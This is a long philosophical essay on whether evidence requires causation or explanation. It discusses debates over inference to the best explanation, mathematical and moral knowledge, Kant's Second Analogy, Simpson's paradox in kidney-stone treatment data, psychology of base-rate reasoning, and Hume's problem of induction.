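Climenhaga (2016), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, rejects the formula even for smoking. He argues that if smoking and cancer had no explanatory connection, the data would be a fluke, and we should not expect a fluke to continue. If we think there is a 1% chance that the data are a fluke, the probability that Joe smoked, given his cancer, is 0.99 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.3, or 69.6%. Learning that there is an explanatory connection raises it to 70%. The effect is small, and he accepts that it shrinks as data accumulate. It also doesn't depend on which explanation is true, since Fisher's gene would rule out a fluke just as well.

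Roche and Sober answer that a correlation without an explanatory connection need not be a fluke, as with bread prices and sea levels. Climenhaga accepts that example but thinks his principle holds once we know the relevant dates. Roche and Sober reply that other counterexamples involve places instead of times. Climenhaga seems right that we trust the 70% only because we think the pattern is not an accident. An explanation is the usual reason for thinking so, but there could be others.

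Lange's reply began with a 2017 example in which someone steals a jewel from a safe and investigators find a single blond hair inside. Jones, one of the suspects, is blond. Lange argued that we should become more confident of Jones's guilt if we learn that it would explain the colour of the hair, because this removes a doubt about whether the thief left it. Roche and Sober (2019), in *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, object that the information only rules out the possibility that Jones is the thief and somebody else left the hair. Ruling out one way for a hypothesis to be true normally counts against it.

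A calculation with invented numbers shows what they disagree about. Suppose Jones initially has a 20% chance of being the thief, there is a 50% chance that the thief left the hair, and anyone else who might have stolen the jewel or left the hair has a 30% chance of being blond. The blond hair raises the probability of Jones's guilt to 35%. If we then rule out only the possibility that Roche and Sober mention, the probability falls to 29%. If we instead learn that the thief left the hair, whoever he was, it rises to 45%. In *What Inference to the Best Explanation Is Not*, Lange (2020) argues that in real life, learning that the hair would be the thief's if Jones were guilty is also evidence that it would be the thief's if somebody else were. That is plausible, but Lange concedes that it depends on our background opinions, and that explanation always affects confirmation through such opinions.

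His other example is from physics. In the early twentieth century, the hypothesis that light comes in discrete units, or quanta, correctly predicted the mix of colours that an ideal hot body gives off. Einstein and a few others thought light might really consist of quanta, so this success led them to expect that the hypothesis would also be right about how light knocks electrons out of metal. Most physicists thought any such agreement would be a coincidence, so they did not take the first success as a reason to expect a second.

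Roche and Sober have since clarified that they claim only that their formula holds in many realistic cases with plenty of frequency data. Lange accepts their verdict about Joe but argues that explanatory assumptions make the sample relevant to him. If Joe were an extraterrestrial, we would not apply human smoking rates to him, because the explanation of his habits would probably be unrelated to the explanation of ours. We also couldn't learn anything about him by grouping him with a thousand known smokers and noting that at least 99.9% of the group smoke.

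Lange adds an example that doesn't involve frequencies. In 1767 Joseph Priestley considered the finding that a charged metal cup exerts no electric force on a charge inside it. Physicists already knew that a uniform hollow shell would exert no gravitational pull on anything inside, and that this follows from gravity's weakening with the square of the distance. Priestley took the similarity as evidence that the electric force weakens in the same way. He could infer this without a sample of forces because he had reason to think that the two facts had the same kind of explanation.

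Ward gives a similar case from chemistry in *Causal Inference as Inference to the Best Explanation*. The molecules in one family of sodium salts differ only in the number of carbon units in a chain, and that number has no limit, so no sample could include every salt. But if salts with short, medium and long chains all burn yellow, a chemist can conclude that chain length makes no difference and that the untested salts will burn yellow too.

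These examples show that we often use explanatory beliefs to decide which cases to treat as alike. Roche and Sober can accept this, since their formula applies after we have made that decision. So explanation, like causal knowledge in the earlier cases, has an important role in choosing probabilities, but the examples don't show that every use of evidence depends on explanation.

### Believing something because it is true

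On Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin's definition of knowledge, a person knows a fact if and only if that fact explains why she believes it. This is like Goldman's causal theory with explanation in place of causation. Davies (2025), in *Consequences of Explanationism*, doubts that the condition is sufficient for knowledge and argues that it is not necessary.

In one of Davies's cases, a mother sees that her son has yellow eyes and infers that he is a demon. She thinks all demons have scurvy, so she concludes that he has it. In the story, scurvy did turn his eyes yellow. So it is because he has scurvy that she believes he does, but it is hard to accept that she knows it. His yellow eyes indicate scurvy, but she has no good reason to treat them as a sign of it.

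Davies argues that someone can know a fact even if that fact doesn't explain their belief in it. In the example, Smith reads the date 1936 on a coin and puts it in his piggy bank. The next morning he believes that there is a 1936 coin in the bank, and there is. But the coin's being there that morning doesn't explain his belief, because he would believe it even if the coin had vanished overnight. So on Bogardus and Perrin's theory, he doesn't know that it is there. They have to say the same if a thief took Smith's coin in the night and, by luck, left another 1936 coin that Smith had never noticed. It seems wrong to treat the two cases alike.

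A looser theory can distinguish the ordinary case from the theft case by allowing a third fact to explain both the belief and its truth, as Achinstein does for evidence. Smith's putting the coin in the bank explains why he believes there is a 1936 coin there. It also explains why there is one in the ordinary case, but not in the theft case, because the coin that remains was already there.

Davies's other counterexamples concern deduction. A reader of *Wuthering Heights* who knows that Hareton's father and Mrs Heathcliff's mother were siblings concludes that Hareton and Mrs Heathcliff are cousins. Their being cousins does not explain the reader's belief, since he worked it out from their parentage. Bogardus and Perrin say that a sound deduction lets a person "see" the conclusion in the premises. Davies answers that if seeing the conclusion means knowing it, seeing it cannot explain the belief,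 because the knowledge does not come before the belief. If it means drawing the conclusion, he argues, their being cousins does not explain that either.

The looser theory can deal with this case too, if it allows non-causal explanation. The parentage explains both why the reader believes that they are cousins and why they *are* cousins, though it doesn't cause them to be. *An Application in Epistemology* revises Goldman's theory in this way by adding links in which one fact holds in virtue of another, as when someone in the room owns a dog because Ellie is in the room and owns one. This also helps with the general facts that Goldman could not explain.

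### Numbers

Mathematics is a harder test for the explanatory view, because numbers, if they exist, are not in space or time and do not affect anything. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf's "Mathematical Truth" (1973) presents a dilemma. "There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17" looks like the same kind of sentence as "There are at least three large cities older than New York". If it is true in the same way, it is about objects called numbers, and the causal theory of knowledge that Benacerraf favoured makes knowledge of them seem impossible. We could instead say that a mathematical sentence is true if it follows from certain axioms. That would explain how we know it, since we can find proofs, but not why following from axioms should make a sentence true.

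Hartry Field restated the problem in 1989 without a causal theory of knowledge. He asked for an explanation of why mathematicians' beliefs about mathematics are mostly true. Proof explains much of this, since correct reasoning from true axioms leads to true theorems, but it does not explain why mathematicians mostly accept true axioms. He compared this to a person claiming that nearly all his beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are true, although nothing could explain their accuracy. We would be right to doubt him, and Field thought that someone who believes in numbers is in a similar position if no explanation is possible even in principle.

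In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), David Lewis argued that knowledge requires a causal link only to facts that could have been otherwise. We need some contact with donkeys to know about them, he thought, because there might have been none. But we cannot sensibly say how our opinions would differ if there were no number seventeen. Lewis also thought that mathematics is more certain than any theory of knowledge that conflicts with it.

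Lewis's reply deals with the demand that our beliefs would have been different if the facts had been. But our beliefs could have been different even though the facts could not. Someone who accepts a theorem because a coin landed heads believes something that could not have been false. The coin is no evidence for the theorem, since he would have accepted a falsehood just as readily if he had tossed the coin to decide whether to believe it.

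Justin Clarke-Doane develops Lewis's point in "What Is the Benacerraf Problem?" (2017) and other work. He asks which missing explanations would undermine our beliefs. He argues that information can undermine them only by giving us reason to doubt either that they would have been different had the truth been different, or that they could not easily have been false. If mathematical truths are necessary, the first doubt does not arise. The second may not arise either, if evolution made it nearly inevitable that creatures like us would accept elementary arithmetic. Clarke-Doane also considers the view that every consistent mathematical theory is true of some mathematical objects. On that view, we could hardly have gone wrong, because any consistent axioms we chose would have been true of something.

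Defenders of the explanatory view think this leaves something out. Parents might train a child from birth to believe that a certain long number is prime because they like the look of it. The number is prime, and they were never likely to choose another, so the child's belief could not easily have been false. But once he learns where it came from, he should stop relying on it. A follower of Clarke-Doane can reply that the method could easily have produced a false belief about a different number. This is a good reply, but it means judging a belief by how well its source works in other cases, and Field asked for a reason to think that the source of our axioms works well.

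The probabilistic view does not solve the problem either. Roche and Sober note that Bayesian theory normally gives every logical and mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start, so no discovery could raise it. Yet mathematicians do have evidence short of proof. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that at least half of the numbers from 1 up to any larger number have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. (The number 1 has zero prime factors, and zero is even.) This holds for every number up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next. Someone who had checked the first million cases would have had some reason, though a misleading one, to believe the conjecture. To describe this with probabilities, we need a reasoner who doesn't already know all of mathematics, and there is no standard theory of how such a reasoner should assign probabilities. Both views need more work here, but the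 causal requirement does worse, since its defenders must either deny that the million cases were evidence or exempt mathematics altogether.

### Right and wrong

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), Gilbert Harman argued that moral facts differ from scientific ones in what they explain. A physicist sees a trail of vapour in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she saw the trail includes a proton. Someone else sees children set fire to a cat and thinks that this is wrong. To explain this judgement, we need to mention the burning cat and the observer's upbringing and feelings, but not the fact that the act is wrong. The observer would have made the same judgement whether or not there were moral facts. Harman concluded that the judgement is not evidence of a moral fact in the way that the physicist's observation is evidence of a proton.

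Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1985 that moral facts do explain things. He argued that Hitler did what he did partly because he was morally depraved, and that if he had not been, he would not have done it. Similarly, if burning the cat had not been wrong, the act would have had to be different, perhaps because nobody was hurting an animal, and then the observer would not have judged it wrong. Harman answered that these "if" statements could be true even if moral facts were side-effects of natural facts and explained nothing themselves. Natural facts, such as the cat's pain, would then explain both the wrongness and the judgement.

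But on the looser theory, it would be enough for natural facts to explain both our moral judgements and the moral facts. *An Application in Epistemology* uses its non-causal links to defend moral knowledge this way. It cites Robert Nozick and David Enoch, who each propose a natural property that both causes us to judge an act right and makes the act right. For Nozick this property is being helpful and not harmful to others, and for Enoch it is promoting one's own survival. Evolution would favour creatures that approve of what helps them survive. If survival is also good, their judgements will tend to be true.

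This explanation assumes that survival is good, which is a moral claim. Defenders answer that every inference needs some background theory, and that we also use our senses to check our senses. That is fair, but the conclusion here depends more heavily on the assumption. Someone who thought that survival was bad could accept the same evolutionary history and conclude that our moral judgements are mostly false. The explanation shows that our judgements could be evidence of moral facts, if we already have good reason to accept some of those judgements.

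Harman's argument also does not apply to mathematics in the same way. Physicists use numbers throughout their explanations, and the strawberry example suggests that a mathematical fact can itself explain an event. Many philosophers who believe in numbers for this reason would therefore accept his argument about ethics.

### Experience that affects nothing

According to epiphenomenalism, brain events produce conscious experience, but experience has no effects. Pain would not make anyone pull a hand away or say "That hurts", since brain events alone would do both. Yudkowsky (2012), in *The Fabric of Real Things*, asks whether the theory is meaningful and suggests that a statement about our universe must concern things we can find by following causal links from ourselves, backwards or forwards. Epiphenomenalism seems to pass this test, because we can follow the links back from a person's words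 to her brain and then forwards to her experience.

Without causation, though, evidence is harder to explain than meaning. If experience affects nothing, a person whose brain produced no experience would still say that she was in pain, so her report would seem to be no evidence of pain. Critics also say that the theory defeats itself, because its supporters would have written the same books about experience even if they had never had any.

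Frank Jackson, who defended the theory in 1982 and later abandoned it, replied that brain events cause both the experience and the report. He gave the example of reading in *The Times* that Tottenham Hotspur have won a match, which is excellent evidence that *The Telegraph* has also reported the win, although neither newspaper got the result from the other. A barometer reading and a storm also share a cause, so a defender of the broad causal requirement cannot object to this kind of evidence.

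This answers the objection only for someone who already knows that brain events of this kind produce pain. We can learn about newspapers by reading both, and about barometers by keeping a log. But nobody could keep a log of brain events and experiences that was any use as evidence for the theory, because the experiences would not affect what anyone wrote in it. So for any report,

P(report | brain events produce experience) = P(report | they do not),

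provided the brain events are the same in both cases. Reports therefore give no support to the claim that brain events produce experience at all. They can tell us that somebody is in pain today only if we have some other reason to accept that claim.

David Chalmers takes seriously the theory that experience has no effect on the brain. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he argues that a person is directly acquainted with her own experience, rather than inferring it from its effects, and that having the experience justifies her belief in it. He adds that the experience may be part of the belief, which would connect the two without causation. Critics find it hard to see how something that does not affect her brain could give her a reason to believe in it. If Chalmers is right, the causal requirement fails for the belief that many people regard as their most certain.

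Her acquaintance with her own pain doesn't help someone listening to her. He can only reason from his own case, as Russell's postulate of analogy allows. If he is directly aware that he feels pain when injured, and believes her brain works like his, he can conclude that an injury produces pain in her too. Her saying "That hurts" is then evidence of her pain in the same way the barometer's fall is evidence of a storm.

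## Whether a reasoner needs the concept of cause

A listener who takes "That hurts" as evidence of pain relies on the belief that injuries cause pain. According to the conceptual requirement, every use of evidence depends on a causal belief of this kind. The cases of bread prices and entangled particles do not refute this requirement, because it concerns the reasoner's concepts, not links in the world. Its best-known defence is the Second Analogy, part of Immanuel Kant's reply to Hume in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781).

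### The house and the ship

Hume thought that we see events follow one another and get the idea of cause from the regularity. Kant thought this was backwards, because we could not recognise an event as an event without already using the idea. His argument, which Open Textbooks' *The CPR* (2015) reprints in English, goes roughly like this:

1. Our perceptions always come one after another. Someone looking at a house sees the roof and then the door, and someone watching a ship drift down a river sees it upstream and then further down.
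2. The order of perceptions therefore does not show whether anything has changed. The roof and the door exist at the same time, but the ship is not in both places at once.
3. We can't settle the matter by comparing our perceptions with time itself, because we do not perceive time.
4. The observer could have looked at the house from the bottom up. She could not have seen the drifting ship downstream first.
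5. So to perceive an event, rather than a mere change of view, she must think that the order of things fixes the order of her perceptions.
6. The order of things is fixed only if something in the earlier situation makes the event follow according to a rule, and that is what a cause is.

Kant concluded that we need the concept of cause to experience events, and that every event we can experience has a cause. For Kant, the cause of the ship's movement downstream is some earlier condition that brings about the whole change, such as the current, and not the ship's earlier position upstream. The observer need not know what that condition is.

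If the argument works, it covers nearly all evidence, because we get most evidence by noticing events. The neighbour with the barometer log, for example, would have used the concept of cause every time he wrote down that the barometer had fallen.

### Whether regularity would do

In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), P. F. Strawson called Kant's argument a "non sequitur of numbing grossness". Langton's *Causality and the Second Analogy* explains Strawson's objection with a ball that breaks a window. If the window breaks after somebody throws the ball, and we see both events with the same delay, we must see the throw before the break. But this necessity concerns our perceptions, given the order of the events, so it does not follow that the throw, or anything else, made the window break. Kant moves from the claim that we had to see the events in that order to the claim that they had to happen in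 that order.

Radioactive decay seems to support Strawson. On the standard understanding of quantum mechanics, nothing in an atom's past determines when it will decay. Yet a physicist listening to a Geiger counter hears silence and then a click, and could not have heard them in the reverse order. So step 5 is true of her experience, but step 6 is not. A Kantian could reply that a rule about probabilities is enough, but it is then hard to distinguish a cause from a dependable correlation.

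Rosen (1997), in *The Second Analogy*, thinks Strawson misreads Kant's argument by starting it too late. Strawson assumes that we perceive a series of events and asks whether anything connects them. On Rosen's reading, Kant starts with only a series of perceptions, which could equally well be of a lasting object or of a changing scene. The series alone doesn't show which it is, yet we do see a world of objects and events. So we must already be applying rules that distinguish objects from events, and we cannot have learned those rules from a world we could not see without them.

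This is a better argument than the one Strawson attacked, but it is not clear that the rules have to be about causes. An observer can tell the house from the ship by looking again, because the roof is still where it was and the ship has gone. A Kantian will point out that the roof might have vanished and come back while the observer was looking at the door. To rule that out, the observer need only assume that things usually stay much as they are for a while. This is Russell's postulate of quasi-permanence, which does not mention causes. Software that steadies shaky video has no concepts, but it also separates the camera's movement from a passing ship's, by checking whether the whole picture shifts or only part of it.

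Cao defends Kant differently in *A Defense of the Second Analogy*. Cao argues that an event needs a definite place in time, and since we can't read that place off time itself, we must get it from the event's relation to what came before. Cao considers a man who turns on a light just before he pushes a door open. Both actions come before the door's opening, so either would give it a place in time, but only the push caused it. Cao answers for Kant that the order we rely on is the causal order, and that if we placed the opening by reference to the light, we would think the light had caused it. The second claim seems false, because people often place events by reference to unrelated ones, as when someone remembers that the phone rang just after the news ended.

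Arthur Schopenhauer made a similar complaint in the nineteenth century, in a work available in English on Project Gutenberg. A man leaves his house and a tile falls from the roof and hits him. He knows that he left before the tile fell, although his leaving did not make it fall. The notes of a tune also follow one another without causing one another, and people knew the order of day and night long before they knew its cause. Kant can reply that something else made the tile fall, but the man knows the order without knowing what that was. Schopenhauer still thought we need the concept of cause. He thought we use it even earlier than Kant had supposed, when we take a sensation to be the effect of an object outside the body. If he is right, all our perception is causal inference, but this doesn't show that every possible mind must work that way.

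How much Kant proves depends on what he means by "cause". Nussbaum, in *Schopenhauer's Rejection of Kant's Analysis of Cause and Effect*, defends him against Schopenhauer by reading "cause" purely as a rule for ordering perceptions in time, which leaves out any idea of one thing producing another. On that reading, a reasoner needs only the idea of a dependable order. The neighbour with the log has that idea, and so does anyone who accepts the probabilistic view.

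The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* attributes a stronger view to Kant. He distinguished the rule that a stone always gets warm after the sun shines on it from the law that the sun warms the stone. Under the law, the warmth *must* follow, and he held that we add this "must" ourselves rather than learn it from experience. But his examples of the house and the ship give no reason to think a forecaster has to add it. Gerd Buchdahl, whose interpretation Rosen rejects, thought Kant was arguing only that we have to look for causes, with no guarantee of finding them. A person could do that while using whatever correlations she had.

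### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl's concept of cause goes beyond regularity. He sorts questions into three levels. The lowest level covers what to expect given what we see, such as how probable a storm is when the barometer falls. The second covers what would happen if we did something, such as how probable a storm is if we push the needle down ourselves. The highest covers what would have happened if things had been different, such as whether yesterday's storm would have come if the pressure had been high.

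Pearl writes the answers to the first and second questions as P(storm|fall) and P(storm|do(fall)). With the barometer figures used earlier, the first is 0.6125 and the second is 0.2375, which is the overall probability of a storm. A record of how often falls and storms occur together is enough to calculate the first number but not the second, because a barometer that caused storms could leave the same record. Pearl argues that, in general, information from one level does not settle questions on the levels above it.

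On this account, prediction needs no concept of cause. Support in the weak sense also belongs to the lowest level, because it depends only on ordinary probabilities such as P(storm|fall).

### Treating kidney stones

Some well-known medical figures show how far a forecaster can get on the lowest level and where she has to stop. Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones. Open surgery, treatment A, succeeded in 273 of 350 patients. Treatment B, which removes the stone through a small puncture in the back, succeeded in 289 of 350. In 1994 the statisticians Steven Julious and Mark Mullee drew attention to what happens when we separate the patients by the size of their stones:

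| Stones | Treatment A succeeded | Treatment B succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than treatment B for both small and large kidney stones, but B did better overall. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, happened because surgeons used B mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat.

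Suppose a forecaster picks one of these 700 records at random and has to guess whether the treatment worked. The probability of success is 80% before she reads anything and 83% if she reads that the patient had B, so B is evidence of success. But if she already knows that the stone was small, the probability is 88%, and learning that the patient had B lowers it to 87%. If she knows that the stone was large, the same news lowers it from 72% to 69%. Her judgments are consistent because what a fact supports depends on what else she knows, as it did with Good's crows. She doesn't need to know why the figures reverse.

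A doctor with a new patient needs to know more. If she compares 83% with 78% and chooses B, she chooses the treatment that did worse for patients of both kinds. A patient's having had B was a good sign mainly because it suggested a small stone, and she cannot make a stone smaller by choosing B. She should ask how all 700 patients would have fared under each treatment. Of these, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so the answers are

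- for A, 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%;
- for B, 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%.

These are Pearl's P(success|do(A)) and P(success|do(B)), and they reverse the overall result.

Sometimes we should use the totals instead of splitting the data. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (Lu 2023) describes a drug for high blood pressure that can produce the same pattern. With the numbers in our table, B would be the drug, A would be no treatment, and the rows would separate patients whose blood pressure *afterwards* was low from those whose blood pressure was high. The drug has a side effect, so patients who take it do a little worse in each row. But it also moves many people into the better row, which contains 270 of the 350 who took it and only 87 of the others. Here the doctor should go by the totals and prescribe the drug. The numbers are the same in both cases, so to choose between the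 totals and the rows, she has to know whether the size of the stone affected the choice of treatment or the treatment affected the blood pressure.

She also has to know whether anything else affected both the choice of treatment and the result. The open operations took place between 1972 and 1980 and the punctures between 1980 and 1985, so general improvements in care may have raised B's success rate. If so, A's real advantage was larger than the difference between 83.3% and 77.9%.

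According to Lu, the philosopher Branden Fitelson disagrees and thinks that, from the standpoint of Bayesian confirmation, we should accept the overall figures without considering causes. That is correct for the forecaster. Lu asks whether it is a reasonable way to choose a kidney stone treatment when one treatment was given to the harder cases, and for the doctor it plainly isn't.

The doctor needs the concept of cause to state her question, since "Does A work better than B?" is a question about effects. A defender of the conceptual requirement might say that she, at least, cannot use her evidence without that concept. But this doesn't show that all evidence involves causation, just as needing the concept of a whale to look for evidence about whales doesn't show that all evidence involves whales. The probabilist can treat "stone size influenced the choice" as one more hypothesis and ask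 how probable it is given the records and everything else we know. On this account, causation is part of the hypothesis being supported, not part of the relation between the hypothesis and its evidence.

The doctor might even be able to choose well without the concept. If she assigned treatments by coin toss and kept a log of the results, the two groups would contain about the same mix of stones, and she could choose the treatment with the higher success rate without thinking about causes. But she would have trouble explaining why her log was a better guide than the hospital's, because the explanation is that the size of a stone influences a surgeon's choice of treatment but not a coin toss.

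Questions on the highest level remain open even after a perfect trial. Suppose 73 of 100 patients with large stones recover after A and 69 of 100 after B, and a patient for whom B failed asks whether A would have worked. If A would cure everyone B can cure, then it would have cured only 4 of the 31 patients for whom B failed, or 13%. If A and B tend to suit different people, A might have cured all 31, and the trial results are consistent with both possibilities. A court faces this kind of question when it asks whether a factory caused a particular patient's illness.

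The concept of cause is also useful to the forecaster, because it helps her see when a correlation will stop holding. If the hospital started giving B to everyone, its success rate would drop from 83% to about 78%. She could predict the drop if she knew why B was a good sign, but not from the old records alone. This is probably the best practical argument for the conceptual requirement. But it shows only that a reasoner without the concept would make more mistakes when circumstances changed, not that she would have no evidence before then.

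Causal thinking also depends on what the world is like. Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *Why Does Causal Reasoning Work?*, list features that a system needs if we are to describe it successfully in causal terms. For example, some of its variables must be independent of others, and it must have parts that can change separately. We have to investigate whether a given system has enough of these features, and they give an example from general relativity where causal analysis may not apply. If such systems exist, physicists can still measure them and predict what they will do, and would then have evidence about systems to which the concept of cause did not apply. They would presumably still use the concept when thinking about their instruments.

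### How people weigh evidence

Psychologists have found that people rely on causal thinking when they judge probabilities, and that it often misleads them. In 1980 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 165 people whether it is more probable that a girl has blue eyes if her mother has them, or that a mother has blue eyes if her daughter has them. The two are equally probable as long as blue eyes are equally common among mothers and daughters, because each fact then supports the other equally. Only 75 said so, while 69 thought the inference from mother to daughter was stronger and 21 thought the reverse. Many people seem to find it easier to reason from causes to effects and mistake this ease for strength of evidence.

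Tversky and Kahneman also used a problem about a cab that hits someone at night. Of the city's cabs, 85% are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and in such light she is right 80% of the time. The probability that it was Blue is 0.15 × 0.8/(0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or 41%, but people typically answered 80%, ignoring the number of cabs of each color. Other participants read that the companies were the same size but that Green cabs were involved in 85% of accidents, which leaves the calculation unchanged. They did take the 85% into account, and their typical answer was well below 80%, though still too high. A figure that suggests reckless drivers seems relevant to people in a way that a figure about fleet size does not, much as Wells's mock jurors treated two equally strong pieces of evidence differently.

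In 2007 Tevye Krynski and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people fail at such problems because they cannot fit every number into a causal story. In one of their problems, about breast cancer screening, 2% of women have cancer and most of those test positive. In one version, a woman without cancer has a 6% chance of a positive result. In the other, 6% of women have a harmless cyst that looks like a tumour and causes a positive result. Either way, a woman who tests positive has about a 25% chance of having cancer. Participants who read about the cyst did better and ignored the 2% less often.

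Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. In 2015 Simon McNair and Aidan Feeney found an improvement in one experiment, but only among participants who were good with numbers. In a second experiment they found no overall improvement, although the cause again helped those who were good with numbers more than the others.

Brett Hayes and colleagues found in 2014 that a causal explanation also changes how people respond to a second test. Participants estimated the probability of cancer after one or two positive results. Those who had read what caused the false alarms raised their estimates less after the second. The smaller increase can be correct. If false alarms are random errors, a second positive result raises the probability from 25% to about 85%. If a cyst causes them, it will cause another on the second test, so the probability remains 25%. The cause matters here because it fixes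 a likelihood, the probability of a second false alarm given the first. A clinic with good records of repeated tests could find that probability without knowing the cause.

*Causal Confirmation Theory* (Navarre, Konuk and Mascarenhas, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants read about a parade in ancient Mesopotamia, where a ritual with a bull selected the leaders from among young men and elders. Participants were told that Balthazar was a leader and asked how likely he was to be young. In one condition, 70 of the 100 candidates were young, and 43% of the young and 66% of the elders became leaders. In the other, 40 were young, and 75% of the young and 33% of the elders became leaders. In both conditions, 30 of the 50 leaders were young, so the correct answer is 60%.

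Participants gave higher answers in the second condition, probably because learning that Balthazar is a leader raises the probability that he is young from 40% to 60% there, while in the first condition it lowers it from 70% to 60%. People appear to have confused how strongly the evidence supports a hypothesis with how probable the hypothesis is given that evidence. Some participants also read causal explanations of the figures, for instance that the young did better because they were more athletic. Explaining the selection rates this way made more difference than explaining the numbers of candidates. Navarre and colleagues conclude that people judge support, but calculate it from a causal picture of the situation.

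These experiments describe how people think. They would support the conceptual requirement only if thinking causally were part of weighing evidence *correctly*, and the psychologists' own scoring suggests it isn't. The psychologists count 41%, 25% and 60% as the right answers because the rules of probability give those answers, and they judge whether causal wording helps or hinders people by whether it brings them closer to those answers.

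### Rats and levers

Animals might show whether a creature can use evidence without the concept of cause, if we could tell which animals lack it. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish seeing from doing. The rats learned, in separate trials, that a light came before a tone and that the same light came before food. The light was like low pressure, and the tone and the food were like the barometer and the storm. The rats then had access to a lever they had never used. Pressing it produced the tone for some of them, while the others heard the tone without having produced it.

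The rats that only heard the tone often put their noses into the food tray, as if they took the tone as a sign that the light had been on and food was coming. Rats that produced the tone themselves put their noses into the tray less often. For a different sound, which had come directly before food in training, rats did this about as often whether they produced the sound or only heard it. Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that rats reason about causes, and that existing theories of learning by association could not explain the results.

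Dominic Dwyer and colleagues replied in 2009 that a rat busy with a lever has less time to look for food. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't easily explain the results with the other sound, because pressing the lever should have been just as distracting there. But in 2012 Gunes Kutlu and Nestor Schmajuk showed that a model of ordinary conditioning can also distinguish between a tone that a rat only hears and one that it produces. So the rats' behaviour doesn't settle whether they have anything like our concept of cause.

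If Blaisdell is right, the conceptual requirement is weak enough for a rat to meet. On the associative account, a rat that expects food after a tone has a sensible expectation without any concept of cause. A defender of the requirement can reply, as with the infant and the footsteps, that the rat is only responding to a stimulus. Even if so, what it lacks seems to be the ability to ask whether the tone is a good reason to expect food, and to change its mind if it isn't. A creature that could do this with only the ideas of "often" and "seldom" could weigh the evidence of the neighbour's log.

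## What follows for scepticism

A sceptic about some kind of fact thinks nobody has good reason to believe anything about it. Doubts about numbers and moral facts arise because these seem to affect nothing. Other doubts concern things that would affect us if they existed, such as fires, trees and last year's weather. If evidence requires causation, anyone who casts doubt on causes also casts doubt on all of these.

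### From causes to everything else

Hume held that only the relation of cause and effect takes us beyond memory and the senses. In Section IV of the *Enquiry* he goes on to ask what our beliefs about causes rest on, and his argument runs roughly like this:

1. All reasoning about matters of fact that we have not observed depends on beliefs about causes.
2. We can learn about causes only from experience.
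3. To learn from experience, we have to suppose that the cases we have not observed resemble the ones we have. Millican calls this the Uniformity Principle.
4. We cannot perceive with our senses that this principle is true, and it is not self-evident.
5. We cannot prove it by pure thought, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change.
6. We cannot support it by reasoning from experience, because all such reasoning assumes it.
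7. So no reasoning supports our beliefs about what we have not observed.

Hume noted that bread had nourished him in the past, but he could not see what in bread nourishes people, so the look of a new loaf doesn't guarantee that it will do the same. He thought we expect the new loaf to nourish us only out of custom. The Uniformity Principle's past success can't justify it, because that argument assumes the principle. Someone who trusts a crystal ball could defend it in the same way, by asking the ball whether it is reliable.

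Millican reads the argument as an attack on John Locke, who thought that in inference the mind moves from premise to conclusion through intermediate steps, perceiving at each step a certain or probable connection between ideas. Hume answers that we don't perceive even a probable connection between past loaves and the next one. Some scholars think Hume was only describing the psychology of our expectations, not judging whether they are reasonable. Millican thinks the doubts are genuine but also support Hume's positive view of science, on which we look for order in what we observe and give up hoping to see why it must be so.

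Causes appear only in the first two steps of Hume's argument. The rest also applies to the neighbour with the barometer log, who has no beliefs about what connects barometers with storms but assumes that the next twenty-two years will be like the last twenty-two. So we can't answer Hume just by dropping the causal requirement.

### Whether probability escapes the argument

Millican complained that Hume did not consider whether the mathematics of probability could justify induction. In the twentieth century the philosophers Donald Williams and David Stove argued that it could. They started from the fact, which pollsters rely on, that most large samples closely match the population they come from. This is a fact of arithmetic, and it would hold however disorderly nature was. So if all the ravens in a sample of 1,000 are black, it seems we can be confident that nearly all ravens are black.

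But the arithmetic covers all possible samples, including those nobody could have observed because they contain ravens that have not hatched yet. To apply the result to our own sample, we have to treat it as no more likely than any other to be unrepresentative. This assumes that ravens will not change colour in the future, which again relies on the Uniformity Principle.

Comparing hypotheses doesn't help either, for the same reason that green emeralds didn't count against "grue". Ten thousand nourishing loaves do not favour the hypothesis that bread always nourishes over the hypothesis that it nourishes until midnight tonight and is poisonous afterwards. Someone who began by thinking the two equally probable should still think so, and should therefore worry that tomorrow's bread will be poisonous. The rules of probability allow that starting point.

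Probabilists often reply that if two people regard a series of trials as exchangeable, and neither rules out any value for the underlying tendency, enough data will bring their opinions together, even if they started with different probabilities. This is true, but anyone who regards past and future loaves as exchangeable already thinks that midnight makes no difference. Colin Howson, who defended the Bayesian approach, accepted this in *Hume's Problem* (2000). He thought of probability as a kind of logic, which tells us how to reason consistently from our assumptions but does not supply them. That seems right. Probability theory shows that the assumption enters through the starting probabilities, but Hume's question about what justifies it remains.

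### Whether denying causes refutes itself

Some philosophers have tried to turn the argument against the sceptic. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and sceptic who probably lived around AD 200, reports their reasoning in his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. Suppose somebody says there are no causes. If he has no cause for saying so, nobody need believe him. If he has one, there is at least one cause, so he is wrong.

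The Greek word *aitia* can mean a cause or a reason, and the argument partly depends on this ambiguity. The premises of a proof are reasons to accept its conclusion, but they don't cause the conclusion to be true. A defender of the argument can answer that a reason is someone's reason for a belief only if it influences what they believe. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that people act for a reason only if the reason causes their action, and many philosophers think the same about beliefs. If they are right, anyone who believes, for a reason, that there are no causes is mistaken.

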